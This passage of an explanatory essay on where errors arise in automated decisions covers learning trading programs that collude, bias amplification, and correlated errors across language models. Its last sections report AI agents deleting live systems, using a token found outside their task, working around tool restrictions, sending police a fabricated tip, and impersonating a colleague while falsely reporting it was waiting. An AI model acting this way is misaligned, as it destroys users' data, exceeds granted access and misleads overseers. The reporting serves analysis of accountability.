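The simulated market is more complicated. It includes noise traders, who buy and sell at random, a group of investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. A new asset replaces the old one every period. The learning programs see the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how well every possible trade pays in every situation, and after a trade it revises one entry:

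new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on recent experience, and ρ is the weight on future profits. The programs often choose trades at random early on, then gradually shift to choosing the trade with the highest estimate.

The programs ended up earning profits above the competitive level across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. As collusion increased, prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price. Collusion was weaker when the market had more speculators. Dou and colleagues identified two ways in which it arose.

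When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows fairly clearly whether all the programs kept their trades small. The programs learn that small trades are most profitable after a modest price movement and large trades after a big one. If one program trades too much, the others also make large trades, which works as a punishment even though the programs have no concept of punishment. All the programs' profits then fall for a while.

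When random trading is heavy, a flaw in how the programs learn gradually makes them too cautious. A large trade that coincides with a wave of random orders in the same direction loses a lot of money. The program then sharply lowers its estimate of that trade's value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky large trade makes the estimate too high, but the program repeats the trade and later results correct the estimate. Because the programs are all too cautious, they all make more money. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

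In the punishment case, every program learns well and the harm comes from their interaction. In the second case, each program's own learning produces a wrong estimate, which is an originated error even though the program's owner profits from it. The human instruction in both cases is to maximize one's own trading profit, which any trading firm would give. Correcting the input would therefore require a different instruction, such as an order to compete, which no firm has a reason to issue.

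Brown objects to calling any of this collusion in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025): "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might not count the second mechanism as collusion. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies programs that must each sell a holding by a deadline, also treats learned punishment as the evidence that distinguishes collusion from merely high profits. Other investors lose money whether or not the behavior counts as collusion, but the disagreement affects how it should be classified legally.

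It is less certain how far the result applies to real markets. Dou and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. Their simulated traders know each asset's value exactly, use a simple learning method and face a market whose basic conditions never change. They also learn by trading repeatedly against one another. Real firms usually train such programs in simulations first, because live experiments cost money, and the programs may never trade against one another long enough to develop the same habits. The result does not depend on one kind of trader, however. Colliard reports in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that learning programs acting as market makers also stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices.

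### Tests with language models

Unlike these programs, large language models start with knowledge of markets and respond to written instructions. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for competing firms and quickly raised them above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. In another experiment, automatically optimized instructions led agents to set prices near the monopoly level, and the strategy carried over to markets they had not seen.

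These findings mean that human input matters again, since a firm could cause or reduce collusion by how it words a prompt. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes simulated auctions by Agrawal and colleagues in which sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and the tendency to collude varied between models. Reading an agent's written reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. In one study in the survey, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

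A high price does not prove that agents are colluding, though. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models trading in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, did not reliably reach the competitive price and ended up further from it than human traders do. Some apparent collusion may therefore be poor trading. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated rather than live markets.

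Agents may also fail together without responding to one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors. A market that can absorb many unrelated mistakes could still break down if most of its traders make the same mistake at once.

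## Experiments on how models inherit, enlarge and share human errors

A model trained on human decisions can learn the errors in them without anyone programming them in. If a loan office trains a model on its officers' past decisions, for example, the model can learn any habit they had of underrating applicants from one part of town. Experiments have found that some models copy the bias in their data, some enlarge it and others reduce it. They have also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

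### Measuring bias amplification

Bias amplification compares the skew in a model's answers with the skew in the data it learned from:

bias amplification = skew in the model's predictions − skew in its training data

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of English learners' work, measures bias amplification by subtracting the skew in the training data from the model's skew. Suppose loan officers approved 60 percent of applicants from the north of a city and 50 percent of equally qualified applicants from the south, a skew of 10 points. If a model trained on those decisions approves 65 and 45 percent, its skew is 20 points, so it has added 10 points. A negative result means that the model reduces the bias, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes. This measure differs from the amplification factor, which is a ratio of harms.

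*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of how much programs that label photographs amplify imbalances in their training data. Women were 67 percent of the cooks in the training photographs, but the trained program labeled the cook as a woman 84 percent of the time, an amplification of 17 percentage points. Amplification averaged 5 points across all the activities studied, although fewer than half of them showed any.

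Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, later showed that this measure could get the direction of a bias wrong when the data contained more men than women. In a second set of photographs, men made up 71 percent of the people but only 56 percent of those pictured with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure classed ovens as a male object because 56 percent is more than half, so it recorded a reduction in bias when the program exaggerated the link with women.

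The measure also failed to distinguish wrongly predicting a keyboard when a man is present from wrongly predicting a man when a keyboard is present. Men appeared in 70 percent of the keyboard photographs and in 83 percent of those the program labelled as containing keyboards. The program too often labelled people near keyboards as men, but it missed keyboards in pictures of men. *DPA* (2024) adds that the measure fails on balanced datasets.

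Much of the original finding for objects came from the program's cut-off for assigning gender. The program labelled 75.6 percent of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two figures matched, and measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues had proposed, which held the program's gender ratios close to those in the data, reduced it only to 0.021.

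Even a corrected measure of amplification misses the bias a model inherits. A model that reproduces its training labels perfectly scores zero, however prejudiced the people who supplied the labels were. To measure inherited bias as well, researchers need a task with known right answers.

### A slight bias in judging faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 people for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. For one task, they blended a sad and a happy expression to make 50 faces graded from sad to happy. Participants saw a group of twelve of these faces for half a second and judged whether the group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad.

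Fifty people judged 100 groups each and answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of them sad. The network answered "more sad" 65.3 percent of the time, so the bias grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

Fifty new participants first judged groups of faces on their own and showed almost no bias. They then judged 300 more groups, each time giving an answer, seeing the network's answer and deciding whether to change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted toward its bias. They chose "more sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first 50 groups and 61.4 percent in the last 50.

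For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied earlier participants' answers and then judged new groups. Another fifty worked with the answers those fifty gave.

| Stage | With the network | With people instead |
|---|---|---|
| First group answers "more sad" | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
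| New participants, working with a partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| How often they switched when the partner disagreed | 32.7% | 11.3% |

Neither of the small rises in the right-hand column was statistically significant.

Participants' answers also depended on whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3 percent in the last block. When they presented human answers as a machine's, the share rose to 54.6 percent, although similar answers had no detectable effect on participants who knew a person had given them.

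To find out why the network enlarged the bias, Glickman and Sharot retrained it on different sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight tilt to "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

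The last row shows the mechanism most clearly, because random labels have nothing to do with the faces and the network can only guess. Guessing "sad" 53 percent of the time, the same rate as in the labels, would match 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2 percent, of them, while always guessing "sad" would match 53 percent. Training favors whichever rule matches more labels, so the network learned to answer "sad" every time. The participants' labels were partly informative and partly noise, and the noise allowed a slight bias to grow.

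The experiment comes close to applying both tests for classifying errors. The bias nearly disappeared when the labels were correct, and it did not grow when people learned from the same kind of answers as the network. The 3 points the network inherited are an amplified error. The other 12 are closer to a joint error, because they required both noisy, skewed answers and a training method that favors the more common answer in uncertain cases.

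The network was nevertheless right slightly more often than the people it learned from, 66 percent of the time against 63. These figures imply that in every 100 groups, people wrongly answered "sad" about 20 times and "happy" 17 times. The network's mistakes were more lopsided, with about 25 wrong "sad" answers and 9 wrong "happy" ones.

Working with a machine can also improve human judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A program that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised the average bias in their own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two programs influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

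A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men appeared in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2 percent of the time, up from 32.4 percent.

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they did not train a second network on the more biased answers, so they observed only one cycle of the feedback loop. They also left open how long the acquired bias lasts. Warnings may help limit it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it, and warnings reduced the bias they picked up.

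Large language models show a similar pattern. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. GPT-4o had instructions to rely on its instincts when uncertain, which may have enlarged the effect. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models also add biases of their own, such as preferring text written by language models to text written by people. If that preference did not come from the training data, it is an error that originated with the models.

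### Why errors stop cancelling out

Using one model for many decisions can increase the total error even if no single judgment gets worse. Suppose 100 loan officers each estimate a different applicant's spare monthly income. Their estimates are typically off by €500, but they are too high as often as too low, so most of the errors cancel out in the lender's total lending. Now suppose one model makes all 100 estimates. It is also typically off by €500, but it makes the same error with overtime pay every time, so all its estimates are too high and the errors add up.

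If each of *n* judgments has an error variance of s² (the typical error squared) and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², divided by *n*². For independent officers, *r* is 0, the variance is *s*²/100, and the typical error of the average is €50. For the model, *r* is 1, the variance is still *s*², and the typical error is €500. Over 100 loans, the total error is €5,000 for the officers and €50,000 for the model.

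| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average of 100 estimates | Independent judgments that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | €165 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | €319 | 2.5 |
| 1 | €500 | 1 |

Adding judgments shrinks only the second term of the formula. With a correlation of 0.4, a million estimates are only as informative as about 2.5 independent ones.

Both extremes are idealized, since loan officers share training and habits, and a real model's errors vary from one applicant to the next. Also, when errors cancel out, only the lender's totals benefit. An applicant wrongly refused by one officer gains nothing when another officer is too generous to someone else.

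### Different models, same mistakes

An institution could try to make errors more independent by using several models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same errors. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, they compared 71 language models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their joint errors, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

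Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, in which each firm filled one job, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favored candidates could choose among several offers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that using one algorithm everywhere is less harmful than many suppose, but concedes that several equally good algorithms provide more information.

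Studies from 2026 confirm that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. By a formula equivalent to the one above, their nine votes counted as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly.

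Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading models doubled the independent evidence, but these three models' vote alone was still more accurate.

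The accuracy of each model can therefore matter more than the variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, it is:

chance that both accept it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7 percent. Halving each model's acceptance rate to 5 percent reduces that 3.7 percent to about 1.7 percent, while lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces it only to 2.8 percent. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

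People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine models on the same tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much wider gap in forecasting, with a correlation of 0.77 among three models and typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But Spiro measured errors against yes-or-no outcomes, and an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 correlation may therefore reflect surprising events more than similarity between the models.

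A related objection to the whole field is that two models may fail together just because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the 2025 study, which Garg had worked on. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. However, they inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to every model would look like a hard question. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

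Kohli's study partly separates the models' shared blind spots from the difficulty of the questions, which it measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. At least on these tasks, the models therefore seem to share blind spots beyond the questions that people also find hard. The cause doesn't change a lender's total losses, because errors that coincide don't cancel out either way, but it matters for deciding whether replacing people with models made things worse.

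### When automation reduces human error

The best-known evidence that a model can reduce human error comes from bail hearings, where American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on past New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released. In a simulation, following the program's ranking would have cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, judges could have used the ranking to jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

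The judges err partly because they are inconsistent. A later paper co-written by Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, notes that judges differ greatly in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that the same judge varies from day to day. A fixed program always gives the same answer for the same file.

Another difference is that the bail program's training labels recorded what defendants did after release, whereas the face-judging network's labels were people's opinions. If the bail program had been trained to imitate judges, its labels would have reflected their leanings. People influence court records too, but the records gave the program something to learn from besides the judges' views.

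The main problem with the result is that courts observe only what released defendants do. Judges may jail some defendants because of warning signs they notice in the courtroom that are not in the file. Those defendants would then be riskier than released ones with similar records, and the program would underestimate the danger of releasing them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting with defendants whom lenient judges had released, letting the program choose which of them to jail, and comparing the outcome with that of stricter judges. This works less well for defendants whom even lenient judges jail, so the estimate of 41.9 percent fewer people in jail is harder to verify.

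Judges may also have aims beyond the outcome the program predicts, such as avoiding violent crime in particular or treating racial groups equally. A simulation also assumes that courts follow the program. In practice judges can usually overrule it, which improves decisions if they have relevant information the program lacks, but otherwise brings back the inconsistency the program was meant to remove.

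A more accurate program can still increase the total error if its errors all go in the same direction. The officers' typical error is €500 per loan, but with a correlation of 0.1 among their errors, the lender's average error over 100 loans is €165. A single model with perfectly correlated errors would reduce the lender's total error only if its typical error per loan were below €165, although any typical error below €500 would give applicants more accurate decisions.

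## LLM agents at work: disputed outages and deletions, 2025 to 2026

An LLM agent can act on its own output by running commands, changing settings or deleting files with whatever access it has, whereas a program that predicts what defendants will do only informs a judge, who can ignore it. Several outages and deletions involving LLM agents became public between December 2025 and October 2026. In most of them, the parties disagreed about whether a person or the agent was at fault.

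### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. It affected parts of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter later blamed Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

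Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions as that person. The engineers had also gone ahead without a second person's approval, which such changes normally need. A senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that someone had misconfigured a role, or set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also pointed out that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Afterwards it trained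 staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

The two sides also disagree about the earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event did occur, but in another part of the company.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The claim that it did therefore rests on the word of unnamed sources. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the deletion as a teardown and replacement with CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building cloud systems from a written template, but doesn't name a source for this.

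### Would an engineer have done the same?

Amazon is right that the excess permission was necessary. Without it, Kiro could not have deleted a live system, and an engineer who had it could have done the same damage. But the outage also required a choice to delete:

chance of an outage = chance of excess access × chance of choosing deletion, given that access and task × chance that nobody stops it

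The misconfigured role raises the first factor for both people and agents. Amazon's argument shows only that the second factor is above zero for people, not that it is as high as Kiro's. Suppose engineers making a certain repair would rebuild the live system once in 1,000 times, and an agent once in 50. Either could cause the outage, but the agent would cause it 20 times as often.

If the two rates are similar, this is an amplified error under the manual-execution test, because a person with the same role and task would have made the same mistake. If the agent's rate is much higher, the error is joint. Both classifications count setting up roles as human input, which places the pipeline boundary at deployment. If only the engineer's request counts as human input, and that request was sound, the error originated in the agent.

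Deleting an environment can make sense. Engineers often rebuild a test environment from its template because that is quicker than repairing it. Most would hesitate to do this to a system customers were using, but a hurried engineer could mistake it for a test environment.

Amazon probably has most of the evidence that could settle the matter. The engineer's request would show whether a person had asked for a rebuild. Kiro's log would show whether it had information that the system was live, and whether it asked before deleting anything. Amazon's remark about the default setting doesn't establish whether Kiro asked, because what an account is permitted to do is separate from whether the agent asks first. If Kiro proposed the deletion and the engineer clicked "yes", a person made the final decision, as the Citigroup trader did at the last confirmation window. But the senior employee's comment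 that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests otherwise.

Amazon could also give engineers and repeated runs of the agent the same task and access in a copy of the system, and compare how often each chose deletion, but this would take many trials. If none of 100 engineers chose deletion, their true rate could still be 3 percent, because at that rate 100 engineers would all avoid deletion about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a deletion. Records of past changes by people and by agents might provide that many cases with less work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no counts.

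Peer review is a sensible safeguard whether a person or an AI made the error. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access without it, "AI or not". Quinn's practical objection is that reviews need staff, and Amazon has been laying off thousands of employees.

### The retail site in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March, once for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a staff meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The executive in charge had also written about adding "controlled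 friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon concluded that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

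Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Both accounts can be true if the rule already existed or if managers dropped it.

Even by Amazon's account, the tool was part of the process that led to the mistake. An up-to-date wiki would probably have prevented it, so the corrected-input test rules out an error that originated purely in the tool. The result of the other test depends on what the wiki page looked like. If the page contained the wrong instruction, an engineer reading it would probably have followed it too, and the tool passed on a human error. If the page was visibly old, a reader might have distrusted it, but the engineer saw only the tool's advice, so the error would be joint. The word "inferred"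 fits this second version slightly better, since it suggests that the page did not state the advice explicitly.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

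The agent had no credential for that, but it found a token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete production data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which lets other programs give Railway instructions. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

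The volume held the production data, and the recent backups disappeared with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Crane blamed both suppliers, Cursor because it had advertised guardrails against destructive actions and Railway because it had let one request destroy everything. Cursor does not appear to have published a reply. Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. Crane's and Railway's accounts conflict on other points.

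| Question | Crane, 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower powers? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
| Did a recent backup survive? | Apparently not | Yes, off-site, although the deletion made backups look unavailable | Yes, but the customer couldn't see it |
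| Did PocketOS lose data? | Yes, three months of bookings | No, Railway recovered everything | The loss was temporary |

Crane's complaint about tokens is partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited to part of a customer's systems but not to one kind of action, such as changing a domain name. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and after the incident the company extended the delay to its API. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane and Railway then worked together on better safeguards.

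Later retellings added mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor and that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage. Crane treats Anthropic and Cursor as separate suppliers. The 30-hour figure is how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data, and by then PocketOS's customers were working again from the old backup.

If human input means only the assigned task, that input was sound and the error originated in the agent. An engineer doing the same job might have deleted a test volume, but few would have taken a token from an unrelated file and used it without checking what the volume contained. If human input also includes how the agent was deployed, people and the agent share the error, because keeping the token out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the deletion. Railway's lack of a delay before deletion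 was a latent fault, much like Knight's unused code.

Amazon's defense in the Kiro case would be weaker for the PocketOS agent, because Kiro worked with its operator's permissions, whereas the PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a deletion that is closer to pure amplification of human error. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to mix up real systems with those that were safe to delete, so it erased the live site instead of clearing up duplicates. A correct setup would have prevented this, and a person relying on the same wrong information could easily have deleted the same things. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on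 the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes.

### A Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the report and the broadcaster's response.

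Both sides agree that the edited season is gone and that the production company, Mastiff, has to cut it again from the raw material. The broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere to 2027. The newspaper's unnamed sources say the deletion happened after Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server. TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the loss to the "human factor" and "not AI", and also said a backup had failed. TV4 did not run the server, so its knowledge may be second-hand.

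Lindqvist denied that an agent had "acted independently", but Landymore points out that this does not rule out AI involvement. An employee might have told an AI tool to clear a folder and named the wrong one. The tool would then have amplified a human error, and both *Aftonbladet*'s sources and Lindqvist could honestly have described the event as they did. If the agent picked the folder itself, the error originated with the agent. Outsiders cannot classify the case without Mastiff's logs. If Lindqvist is right about the backup, it was a latent fault that would have made any deletion just as damaging, whether a person or an agent caused it.

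### Anthropic's review of its own models

Model developers can look for such incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and everyday work at the company. The models exploited software flaws on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

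Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). When the model could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The term also seems to fit the PocketOS agent, which looked for another way to continue after encountering mismatched credentials.

The best-documented case is different because no restriction blocked the model's action. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police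 a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

This looks like a joint error. A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the tip, but a person with the same incomplete instructions would have been very unlikely to invent evidence about a murder.

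The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. They found it in the website's records, where a spam filter had flagged it and kept it from reaching investigators and doing harm. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, and it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches it reliably.

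### What incident reports cannot show

These cases don't show whether agents make more mistakes than people, because only publicized incidents are included, and an agent that deletes a database is more newsworthy than an engineer who does. Suppose agents and engineers do the same number of tasks and delete live databases equally often. If newspapers report half of the agents' deletions but only one in 100 of the engineers', readers will see 50 deletions by agents for every one by an engineer. Agents' mistakes can also be underreported, since companies that sell agents have a reason to keep quiet about failures or blame the user.

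The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists three reports on the PocketOS deletion. If all three rely on Crane's post for what the agent did, they share any mistakes in it and add little evidence about the agent's role.

The number of uneventful runs is usually unknown too, and even a company with complete records has to decide which runs to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched its run transcripts in several stages.

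| Transcripts | Serious incidents found | Transcripts per incident |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 security tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access in a wider search | 4 | 2.3 million |
| About 481 million in the whole wider search | 4 | 120 million |

The apparent rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 from the first row to the last, mainly because the wider search included many runs with little opportunity for such an incident. None of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. The first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Systematic studies of recorded runs can reduce selection bias by choosing the runs before anyone knows which ones failed.

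An agent's apology is even weaker evidence. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presented this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

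A language model that has to explain an earlier action writes text that fits the conversation so far, which here included the deletion and a question about why it had happened. It might have written much the same apology if it had misread a label or never considered the risk at all. The apology can help identify the cause only to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than another:

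strength of evidence = chance of this apology if the agent guessed ÷ chance of this apology if something else caused the deletion

If the ratio is close to one, the apology is almost no evidence of the cause. An investigator could estimate the ratio by giving the log to a model that had no part in the run and asking it to explain the deletion as if it had been responsible. If that model produced an equally convincing confession, the original would provide no evidence beyond what is in the log.

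Parts of the apology can still be checked. The log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, which it admitted not reading. The agent quoted one rule against guessing and another against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. It confessed to breaking the git rule, but read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, which was a request to a hosting company. Anything the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of its reasons than the apology, because the outcome and Crane's question could not have influenced it.

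## Where errors enter in recorded runs of LLM agents

Researchers who run agents on test tasks can record every message and command, so unlike outsiders reading about an incident, they can trace a bad result to the step where something first went wrong. Most of their studies cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents fail, but they give evidence on whether errors begin with the person's instruction, the agent or the tools around it.

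In one such record, from a simulated software company, an agent was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The error originated in the agent, since the instruction was sound and hardly any human assistant would have done this.

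### Ninety-five failed runs

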